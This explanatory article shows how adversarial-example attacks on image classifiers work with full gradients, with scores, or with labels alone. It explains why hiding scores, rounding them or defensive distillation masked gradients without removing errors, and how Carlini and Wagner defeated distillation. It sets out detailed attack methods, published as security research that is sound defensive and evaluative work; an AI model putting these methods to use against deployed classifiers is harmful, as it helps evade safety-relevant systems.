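# Why hiding scores and gradients failed as a defense against adversarial examples

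## What an attacker can see: gradients, scores or only the label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives a typical case in which a neural network recognises a tiger cat in a photograph but labels it "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values. A person often cannot tell the two pictures apart. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists earlier attacks, including some on spam filters in 2004. It dates the methods relevant here to 2013, when the groups of Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently worked out how to compute such changes.

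Many of the defenses that followed withheld information from attackers but left the model's errors in place. Some systems returned only a class label, some rounded their scores, and some had gradients too small or too erratic to use. Defenders hoped that an attacker who could not tell which way to change a pixel would never find an input the model misclassified. Later attacks found such inputs using only the label.

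### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a greyscale picture and three for each pixel of a colour one, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Inception-v3, a network used in many experiments on this subject, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. The network's layers turn that list into one raw value for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. "Scores" can mean either the logits or the probabilities, depending on which a system returns.

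Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes there is only one difference, z, and softmax reduces to 1/(1 + e^−z).

That makes a very small example possible. Take a picture with one pixel, x, between 0 and 1, and two classes, A and B. Let the logit of A exceed the logit of B by

z = 7 − 10x.

The original picture is x = 0, where z is 7 and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^−7), or about 0.9991. The classifier predicts A as long as z is positive, which holds up to x = 0.7, and predicts B past that point. The decision boundary is where the predicted label changes. It is a single point here, but in a real image classifier it is a surface in a space of many thousands of dimensions. Suppose also that A is the right answer for every x, so that each prediction of B is a mistake.

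### The size of a perturbation

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an input x′ as a valid adversarial example for a natural input x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between the two inputs is at most some small number ε. The difference between the inputs is the perturbation. The definition limits its size because an unlimited change could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a bus, and "bus" would then be the correct answer.

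*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual measures of distance between an original image and an altered one: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one value. The same alteration can be small in one measure and much larger in another. Shifting all 268,203 values of an Inception image by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 but an L2 distance of about 5.2, whereas changing one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives 1 for both. Carlini and Wagner hold that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly, and a limit in one of them is best read as a convention that makes results comparable.

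In the one-pixel picture, L2 and L∞ are the same, and the nearest mistake is 0.7 away. The classifier therefore has an adversarial example at x = 0 if the limit is 0.75, but not if it is 0.5. An attacker may want a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack). With two classes these goals are the same, but with a thousand, targeted attacks are much harder.

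Robust accuracy is the share of inputs in a test set that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each of them within the limit.

### Three levels of access

Attacks differ in what the attacker can see. White-box access means seeing the whole model, including its weights. Black-box access means only sending the model inputs and seeing its replies, and each input with its reply is called a query. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, where the reply includes the model's scores, and decision-based ones, where the reply is only the label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, a 2026 paper, calls these two kinds "soft-label" and "hard-label". The plainest name for the second kind is "label-only".

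| Access | What the attacker learns at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| Full model (white-box) | The formula z = 7 − 10x, and so the slope −10 and the boundary at 0.7 |
| Scores (black-box) | z = 7, or the probabilities 0.9991 and 0.0009 |
| Label only (black-box) | "A" |

Commercial systems often fall between the last two rows. Google's Cloud Vision service, for example, returns confidence values for only a handful of top classes out of many thousands. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found only one designed for such partial scores. They built a better attack for this setting, but a label-only attack still beat it in most of their comparison. Extra scores can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, since the attacker can always ignore them, so the result reflects where researchers had put their effort.

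Without scores from the target, an attacker can also train a substitute model to imitate it, attack the substitute with full access, and try the resulting images on the target.

### With the full model: one step along the gradient

Engineers train a network by using gradients to adjust its weights and reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right class a low probability. A common loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. To do this, the attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how quickly the loss rises or falls as each pixel changes slightly.

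The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

At x = 0 in the one-pixel picture, the loss −log(probability of A) rises with x at a rate of about 0.0091. The rate is tiny because the model already gives A a probability close to 1, but the method uses only the sign of the rate, which is positive, so it increases x. A step of 0.25 lowers z to 4.5 and leaves the label at A, while a step of 0.75 lowers z to −0.5 and the probability of A to 0.38, which changes the label to B.

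Three quarters of the range from black to white is a large change. Real images have more pixels, so each pixel can change less. If the example had a hundred pixels, all starting at 0 and all with the same weight, so that z = 7 − 10(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀), changing each by just over 0.007 would be enough to make z negative. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, in general, if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts its output by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

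For logistic regression, which is a linear model, the step is the most damaging change that the L∞ limit permits. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 percent on clean images to 99 percent after a step of 0.25. For deep networks the step only approximates the most damaging change, yet a more complex network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and move the image back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside. The standard version is projected gradient descent.

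### With scores: the same gradient by subtraction

An attacker without the weights cannot compute a gradient directly. But a gradient is a rate of change, and anyone who can read a value at two nearby points can estimate its rate of change by subtracting and dividing. This is the method of finite differences. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on it. For pixel i they query the model twice, once with the pixel raised by a small h and once with it lowered by h, and compute

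(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h,

where f is a loss that they calculate from the returned probabilities. They set h to 0.0001.

The one-pixel picture starts at the edge of its range, so the attacker can only step upward. The probability of A is 0.999089 at x = 0 and 0.998993 at x = 0.01. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives a slope of −0.0096, against a true value of −0.0091. A step of 0.001 gives a closer estimate, −0.00915, but the two probabilities then differ only from the sixth decimal place on. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) describe this trade-off in *Prior Convictions*. A smaller step makes the estimate more accurate but less reliable, because noise and limited precision can swamp the difference.

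A well-trained network tends to put nearly all the probability on one class, so Chen and colleagues work with logarithms of the probabilities, which partly solves the problem. In the two-class example, log(probability of A) minus log(probability of B) is exactly z. The attacker therefore recovers 7 at the first point and 6.9 at the second, and can calculate the slope of −10 even though the saturated probability is almost flat there.

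Estimating one full gradient for an Inception-v3 image takes two queries for each of its 268,203 pixel values, or 536,406 in all, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore updated 128 values at a time and restricted the perturbation to a coarser grid. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, their untargeted attack succeeded every time with an average L2 distance of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the best white-box attack. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, it succeeded on 88.9 percent of images, with perturbations about three times as large as the white-box ones.

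The attacker's gradient estimate doesn't have to be good, so a defense that only blurs the gradient has to blur it a great deal. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and his co-authors kept the true gradient signs for a random 20 percent of an image's values and chose the rest by coin flip, which made about 60 percent of the signs correct overall. One fast-gradient-sign step with ε = 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60 percent of images.

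### With the label alone

Finite differences fail when the attacker sees only the label. The label is A at both x = 0 and x = 0.01, so the difference is zero, and it stays zero until the pixel passes 0.7.

A query at the far end, x = 1, is more useful. The model returns B, so a boundary must lie somewhere in between, and ten more queries, each halving the interval, locate it to within a thousandth. An image has far too many directions for a search along one line to find the nearest mistake, but label-only attacks still start from an input that the model already mislabels, however different it looks from the original. The attacker then moves that input toward the original. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, a random walk along the decision boundary, was the first to do this effectively on ImageNet.

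Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead rebuilt a score out of labels. They add random noise to the current image many times and count how often the desired label comes back. An image deep inside the target class keeps its label under most of the noise, an image near the edge loses it often, and the count can stand in for the missing probability. Their experiments also put a price on each level of access. All the attacks were targeted, against Inception-v3, with an L∞ limit of 0.05:

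| What the model returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

At the time, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged about $2.40 per thousand queries for one of its services. At that price, the attack in the first row costs less than $30 an image and the one in the last row costs roughly $6,500. Removing the scores made the attack more than two hundred times as expensive, but it still succeeded nine times in ten.

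### Whether an error exists, and whether an attacker finds it

In the one-pixel picture, the classifier is wrong for every x above 0.7, whether the owner publishes the weights, returns probabilities to six decimal places or returns only the label A or B. The attacker's access changes only how hard it is to find these errors.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus its measured risk. The true risk is the model's average loss when each input receives the worst perturbation within the limit, and the measured risk is its average loss under the perturbations that the attack finds. High obscurity means that the attack misses many adversarial examples. One ImageNet defense, which tried to clean images before classifying them, kept 75 percent accuracy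 under the attack from its original evaluation. Uesato and colleagues reduced that to zero with stronger attacks, so nearly all of the apparent robustness had been obscurity. Obscurity caused by the gradients is usually called gradient masking.

Nobody can normally compute the true risk, because that would mean searching every permitted change to every image. Random trials are a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it. Researchers therefore rely on attacks. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak, so Carlini and Wagner treat attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is much harder to obtain.

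Published figures for robust accuracy have the same limitation. *RobustBench* (2020), the standard public ranking, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses its results for 98 CIFAR-10 models at an L∞ limit of 8/255 (eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image) and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255. Each figure is the share of images on which those attacks failed, and the true share can be lower. *RobustBench* therefore also invites results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense.

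## Why hiding scores and gradients looked like a defense

Most of the attacks that researchers published against image classifiers between 2013 and 2016 needed a gradient. A label that stays the same under small changes to the input, as in the one-pixel picture, provides no gradient, so these attacks can't work from labels alone.

Early experiments seemed to show that hiding gradients worked. Defensive distillation, a training method that leaves a network with almost no usable gradient, at first cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100 percent to 0.5 percent. Attacks that estimated the gradient from scores looked just as easy to stop. Reviewing the field in 2017, Brendel and colleagues noted that adding random elements to a model severely impedes such estimates. Other attacks used substitute models, and the defense against them was to train a network on adversarial examples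 made with several substitutes. Brendel and colleagues credited this defense with stopping nearly every attack in a Kaggle competition that year. Defenders thus had an answer to each type of attack in common use, but Brendel and colleagues warned that surviving these attacks proves little.

Hiding the scores was also easy. It doesn't change the label the model gives any image, so accuracy stays the same, and the owner doesn't have to retrain the model. The main alternative was adversarial training, which requires the owner to generate many adversarial examples and add them to the training data.

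Many products showed outsiders only the final decision, without scores. Brendel and colleagues give face-identification systems, autonomous cars and voice assistants as examples. Cloud services often revealed more. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared five services that trained models for customers and answered queries to them. Four returned confidence scores with each prediction, and PredictionIO did not.

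### How little a label reveals

A label drawn from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits of information, which is 3.3 bits for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and just under 10 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. A vector of a thousand probabilities, each stored as a 32-bit number, takes up 32,000 bits, though not all of them are useful to an attacker. A label also usually carries much less than its maximum, because almost every small change to a correctly classified photograph leaves the label unchanged, and a reply the attacker could have predicted carries almost no information.

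The fast gradient sign method needs the sign of the gradient for each of the 268,203 values in an Inception-v3 image. If the signs are unrelated to one another, they amount to 268,203 bits. An attacker who learned ten bits from each label would need at least about 27,000 queries to get them all. An attacker who learned only whether the label changed, which is one bit per query, would need at least 268,203. No known method came close to these minimums.

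An attacker doesn't need all the signs, though. Ilyas and his co-authors later found that getting about 60 percent of them right was enough to fool the classifier on most images. The information-theoretic minimum for that accuracy is about 0.029 bits per sign, or 7,800 bits for the whole image. So counting bits gives a good reason to expect label-only attacks to be slow, but not impossible.

### The same advice from privacy and model theft

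People studying other attacks on machine learning were recommending much the same thing. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) showed that an attacker who knew a person's name could use a face-recognition model to recover a recognisable picture of that person's face. The attack starts with a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the model's confidence that it shows the named person. An attacker with the full model can compute the gradient exactly, while one with only the confidence scores can estimate it by finite differences, as Chen and colleagues later did for adversarial examples. Each estimate takes about two queries per pixel.

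The test models recognised 40 people. When paid online workers saw a face reconstructed from the simplest model, they picked the right person out of a line-up as often as 87 percent of the time. Fredrikson and his co-authors then rounded the model's confidence scores. With rounding to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and with rounding to the nearest 0.1 it produced no image. The likely reason is that, with 40 names to choose from, the model's confidence in any one of them for a blank image is probably around 1/40, or 0.025. That rounds to zero, even after a tiny change to one pixel, so the estimated gradient is also zero.

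Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that owners could avoid these attacks with negligible loss of usefulness, but wrote that they had not yet evaluated whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding. This was a large gap, because a defense that stops an existing attack may not stop a version adapted to it. Still, people worried about adversarial examples could see that rounding had disabled an attack that used the same kind of gradient estimate.

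Tramèr and colleagues studied theft, in which an attacker queries a model that someone else has paid to train and builds a copy. Scores can make this very easy. In a two-class logistic regression with d inputs, the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which leaves d + 1 unknown numbers. The score from each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for all of them. The one-pixel model has two unknowns, so the two readings that gave its slope also give the whole formula. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service and built a copy that agreed with it on every input they tested, using 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents.

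The obvious countermeasure to model theft was called "prediction API minimization", which means returning no more than honest applications need. Its mildest form was rounding the confidence values. For models with a softmax output, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack, and one of the services, BigML, already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one using labels alone. The attack on some decision trees, however, used the confidence values to tell the branches apart, and rounding to three or four places badly damaged it.

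Removing the scores altogether had a much larger effect. The attacker then has to collect labelled inputs and train a copy of the model on them, preferably inputs near the decision boundary, where labels are hardest to predict.

| Model stolen from labels alone | Average queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class linear model | 827 | over 99% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 2,050 | over 99% |
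| Multiclass logistic regression | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Solving equations with the scores had copied multiclass logistic regression models at least as well as the label-only attacks, with a hundredth of the queries. Tramèr and colleagues used the label-only results to warn, correctly, that models could still be stolen. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries, the copy of a neural network would have cost about $54.

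The same figures suggest that a large neural network would be expensive to copy, which a defender could read as good news. But an attacker who wants a single misclassified image doesn't need an accurate copy. The budget for the neural networks was 100 queries per parameter, so the networks had only about 1,100 parameters each. Inception-v3 has roughly 24 million, so copying it at the same rate would take 2.4 billion queries and cost $1.2 million. Tramèr and colleagues themselves doubted that stealing neural networks using only labels would save an attacker any money, but they also pointed out that evading a model seems to be easier than stealing it.

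### Why photographs looked especially safe

Researchers had known for over a decade how to evade simple classifiers using only the labels they output. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a spammer who can send test messages to an account and see which ones the filter blocks. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one that gets through, and wants to get the spam past the filter with as few changes as possible.

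When the filter is linear and its features are continuous, the spammer can work out its weights. The spammer changes the blocked message into the permitted one, a feature at a time. The label must flip at some point, and the message is then next to the decision boundary. From there the spammer alters each of the other features in turn until the label flips again. A feature that needs only a small change has a large weight. The method takes a manageable number of queries because a linear classifier has the same weights everywhere, so measurements at one point on the boundary hold for all of it, which is not true of a deep network.

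For features that are only present or absent, such as words, Lowd and Meek used a different procedure. It starts with the permitted message and repeatedly undoes differences from the spam, or swaps two differences for one, as long as the filter still lets the result through. The Boundary Attack later followed the same broad plan with images. In tests on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median number of queries ranged from 9,000, with a list of 1,000 words, to 261,000, with a dictionary of 23,000. More than half the time, the number of words changed in the disguised message was within 17 percent of the minimum possible.

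Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers that divide the input space into two regions, at least one of them convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose the region that contains the original input and shares its label is convex. The attacker picks a distance C and queries the points that lie C away from the original in both directions along every axis. If one of these points has a different label, it evades the classifier at that distance. If none does, convexity guarantees that every input between them has the original label too. Those inputs are exactly the ones within L1 distance C of the original, where L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the features. In both cases the attacker can adjust C by binary search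 to approach the smallest distance at which evasion is possible, and the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

With L2 distance, the usual measure for images in label-only attacks, this breaks down. The set of inputs within a given L2 distance is a ball, which bulges out between the axes, so the same test points enclose only a small part of it. With D dimensions they guarantee a result within a factor of √D of the best one, which for an Inception image means a perturbation up to 518 times larger than necessary. Nor can a cleverer choice of points rescue the method. Nelson and colleagues proved that to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest L2 perturbation, any algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least

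((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries. To guarantee a perturbation no more than twice the minimum, ε is 1 and the base is 4/3. A greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels then requires more than 10⁴⁸ queries, and for an Inception image the number has over 16,000 digits. When the convex region is instead the one that the attacker wants to reach, the number of queries is polynomial again, but it grows roughly as D⁵, which for Inception is about 10²⁷.

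These figures apply to the worst classifier of a certain kind and to an attacker who requires a perturbation provably close to the best possible one, so they don't guarantee that image classifiers are secure. An attacker facing a real network needs only a change too small to notice, and the theorem doesn't rule out finding one quickly. Still, the theory gave label-only attackers good reason for pessimism, and for a long time nobody produced a practical result to counter it.

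The simplest approach, moving from the photograph in a random direction until the label changes, also did badly. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the shortest route to the boundary. If the boundary is roughly flat and the space has D dimensions, the attacker has to travel about √D times the shortest distance, which is some 500 times for Inception. Brendel and colleagues described the perturbations from such searches as very visible and orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks. They also noted that earlier label-only methods for linear and convex-inducing classifiers did not apply to other models, and wrote that no effective label-only attack scaled to natural images such as those in ImageNet.

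### Switching to "most likely class" mode

By then, Goodfellow and Papernot had already published the main objection to hiding, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (February 2017). They proposed a thought experiment in which an image classifier returns "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" for a picture. A small change to the picture alters those numbers slightly, so the attacker can see which changes favour "cat". The owner then changes the model to return only the most likely class. Small changes to the picture now leave the output at "airplane", so the attacker can no longer get a gradient from it.

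But if the model mistook a picture for a cat before the switch, it still does. Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that the owner had merely given the attacker "fewer clues to figure out where the holes" are.

The definition of an adversarial example depends on the model's labels, not on its scores or gradients, so two systems that give every input the same label have the same adversarial examples and the same robust accuracy, whatever else they return. Removing the scores changes neither. Rounding them also changes neither, provided that the owner still reports the label computed from the unrounded scores.

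The thought experiment does not cover a defense that changes the network itself. Distillation produces a new network, which may label some inputs differently and could in principle make fewer mistakes than the old one. For such cases, Goodfellow and Papernot relied on evidence that adversarial examples made on one model often fooled another that had undergone distillation or adversarial training, even when a direct attack on that model failed. They took this to mean that both kinds of training did more to flatten the model than to correct its errors. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which repeated the thought experiment nine days later, added that nobody had designed either method to mask gradients, so training against attacks could apparently produce masking easily by accident.

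Even a valid proof that adversarial examples exist doesn't show that an attacker can find them. A login page will also let in an intruder who enters the right password, but it is secure because the password is too hard to guess. If finding an adversarial example from labels alone were as hard as guessing a good password, hiding the scores would be a good defense.

The comparison with a password is open to doubt. A wrong password normally gives no hint of how close it was, but an attacker can find the decision boundary between any two images with different labels in a few queries. An image may also have many adversarial examples, while only one password is correct. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that in cryptography a defender can rely on reasonable assumptions to keep a message secret, but that researchers lacked the theoretical tools to show that a defense would rule out adversarial examples.

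None of this shows that an attacker will succeed. Goodfellow and Papernot addressed that gap with a substitute model trained only on the target's labels. This had worked on handwritten digits, where the images in each class look much alike. But according to Brendel and colleagues, nobody had yet shown that a substitute trained this way, on inputs the attacker had made up, would work for more complex images like those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

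## Defensive distillation and saturated networks

Unlike rounding or removing the scores, defensive distillation changes the network itself, and it became the best-known defense that left attackers without a usable gradient. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained an image classifier in two rounds so that its output would barely respond to small changes in a picture, and their test attack then failed almost every time. The following year, Carlini and Wagner showed that adversarial examples still existed. The test attack had failed because the network's logits had become so large that the computer rounded the gradient to zero.

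### Two networks and a temperature

Distillation started as a way to make networks smaller. Geoffrey Hinton and others had trained a small network on the probabilities that a large one assigned to each image, instead of plain labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", and these probabilities carry information about its shape that the label "7" leaves out. Papernot and colleagues made both networks the same size because they wanted resistance to attack rather than compression.

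Both networks use a softmax with an extra parameter, the temperature T. If the logits are z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Raising T moves all the probabilities towards 1/K, and lowering it moves the largest towards 1. With two classes and a logit gap of 7, the leading class has a probability of 0.9991 at T = 1 and 0.517 at T = 100.

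The method has three steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Label every training image with the teacher's probabilities at that temperature, and train a second network of the same size to reproduce them, also at that temperature.
3. Deploy the second network with T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to keep the second network from overfitting its training images. They also differentiated the formula above and found that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to every pixel. The owner sets T back to 1 before deployment, but they argued that the low sensitivity remains because the weights don't change. They said this argument still needed a formal analysis.

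### The evidence for it

Papernot and colleagues tested two nine-layer networks, one trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the other on CIFAR-10. They attacked both with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which several of them had helped to invent. It uses gradients to rank pixels by how much changing them would push the network toward a chosen wrong label, sets the highest-ranked ones to an extreme value, and repeats until the label changes. They stopped the attack after 112 changed values because they thought people would notice anything larger. For each network, they took 100 images and tried to make the network assign each one to each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

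| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled at T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The 0.45 percent in the bottom row is four successes in 900 attempts. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then reported a similar result for the fast gradient sign method, whose success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03 percent to under 1.5 percent at T = 100.

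The gradients shrank even more. Without distillation, the average size of a gradient entry was above 0.001 for 4,763 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for only 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. Papernot and colleagues put the reduction at a factor of up to 10³⁰ and took it to mean that the network had become smoother. But they did their calculations in single precision, the 32-bit number format usual in machine learning. This format loses accuracy below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the measured size of a gradient in that range depends more on the format than on the network.

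They also estimated how many of an image's values an attacker would have to change. Distillation raised the average on MNIST from 1.55 percent to about 14 percent, enough for people to start misreading the digits. This estimate comes from the same attack as the earlier result, so a fault in the attack would distort both.

Papernot and colleagues considered whether attackers would adapt, and wrote that distillation "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers". They thought that existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model, and that an attacker who knew about the distillation would have no clear way to use that knowledge.

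### Why the gradient disappears

The formula that predicted low sensitivity treats the logits as fixed while T rises, but training changes them. Training moves the network's probabilities toward the targets. At T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the logits must be about 100 times larger to produce the same probabilities. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

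The large logits cause no problem while the softmax divides them by a temperature T of 100. When the owner sets T to 1, the softmax uses them at full size and outputs probabilities that are almost exactly 1 and 0.

The effect on the gradient follows from the derivative of the usual loss. For cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability, the derivative with respect to the logit of class i is

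p_i − y_i,

where the target y_i is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. To get the gradient with respect to the pixels, a computer multiplies each of these differences by the gradient of the corresponding logit and adds up the results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out what finite arithmetic does to this sum. Once the probability of the right class rounds to 1 and the others round to 0, every difference is zero, and the whole gradient is zero however steeply the logits change.

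The one-pixel classifier shows the same thing in miniature. Its logit gap was z = 7 − 10x, with the boundary at x = 0.7. Multiplying the gap by 100, as distillation at T = 100 roughly does, gives

z = 700 − 1000x.

This is still zero at x = 0.7, so every input keeps its label. The probability of A is still 1/(1 + e^−z), but at x = 0 the term e^−z is now about 10⁻³⁰⁴. In single precision the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, and the computer rounds to the nearest number it can store, so adding anything smaller than 2⁻²⁴ to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed probability of A is therefore exactly 1 whenever z is above about 16.6, or x is below about 0.683. Single precision can represent the probability of B at lower values of x, because it is stored as a small number rather than a small difference from 1, but it rounds to exactly zero when x is below about 0.6.

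An attacker who starts at x = 0 therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the input unchanged, even though a step of 0.75 would still produce a mistake. Finite differences on the probabilities fail too, because the model returns 1 and 0 at both x = 0 and x = 0.01. The slope has become 100 times steeper, but an attacker can see this only by reading the logits.

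The original experiments contain a hint of this saturation. Papernot and colleagues reported the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 network, counting each wrong answer as zero. At T = 20 this average was 81.06 percent and accuracy was 81.39 percent, so the network's average confidence on the images it classified correctly must have been about 99.6 percent. They presented the rise in confidence as a benefit.

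They also tried replacing the teacher's probabilities with fixed soft labels, which gave the right class a target of about 0.9. The attack then succeeded 86 percent of the time, against about 1 percent with distillation. They concluded that distillation worked because of the teacher's information about similar classes. Saturation is a simpler explanation. Training a network toward 0.9 with an ordinary softmax doesn't push its logits to become huge, so its gradients remain usable.

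### Dividing by the temperature again

If the logits are 100 times too large, an attacker with the full model can divide them by 100 before computing the gradient. In the one-pixel example, this brings back z = 7 − 10x, and the step of 0.75 works again. The attacker changes the logits only while searching, then tests the finished picture on the unmodified distilled classifier, which labels it B.

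Carlini and Wagner did this to the saliency map attack in July 2016. They first worked out why the attack had failed, and found that the reason depended on the version. The original version uses the gradients of the logits. Its inventors told Carlini and Wagner that they had switched to the probabilities for distilled networks, where the gradients of the probabilities vanish.

Switching the attack back to logits doesn't make it work, though, because it gives equal weight to a change in any logit. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 hardly changes the probabilities, but lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the label. The attack can therefore reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises a very unlikely class's logit by 15. Carlini and Wagner believed that the larger logits magnified this weakness. That can't be the whole explanation, since multiplying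 every logit by the same number leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged. The distilled network's logits must also have differed in some less uniform way.

Their repaired attack uses the probabilities, computed from logits divided by T. It picks the pixel with the largest value of

2 × (slope of the target's probability) − (sum of the slopes of all ten probabilities).

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the second term is zero, and the rule chooses the pixel that most raises the target's probability. With T = 100, the attack reached the chosen wrong label on 96.4 percent of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7 percent of the picture. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86 percent of the time and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison isn't quite fair because they had tuned the attack on distilled networks, but it gives no sign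 that distillation made the network harder to fool.

A month later Carlini and Wagner published three stronger attacks, one for each of the usual distance measures. The L2 version looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the perturbation and f is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target, or zero if that difference is negative. The first term keeps the change small and the second disappears once the target class is in the lead. A binary search finds a suitable value for the constant c. Distillation has little effect on this calculation. The softmax doesn't appear in it, so nothing saturates, and if every logit is 100 times larger, a value of c that is 100 times smaller restores the balance.

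They had chosen f after comparing seven candidates, and the comparison showed that saturation also causes problems in undefended networks. Cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had recommended, typically had a slope of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large by the end, so the search produced unnecessarily large perturbations.

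All three attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The average perturbations for a randomly chosen target class were:

| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (L0) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change (L∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had "added almost no value". That is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances rose by nearly 80 percent, but the distilled network was still very fragile in absolute terms. An L2 distance of 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.011, or less than three steps on the usual 256-level scale.

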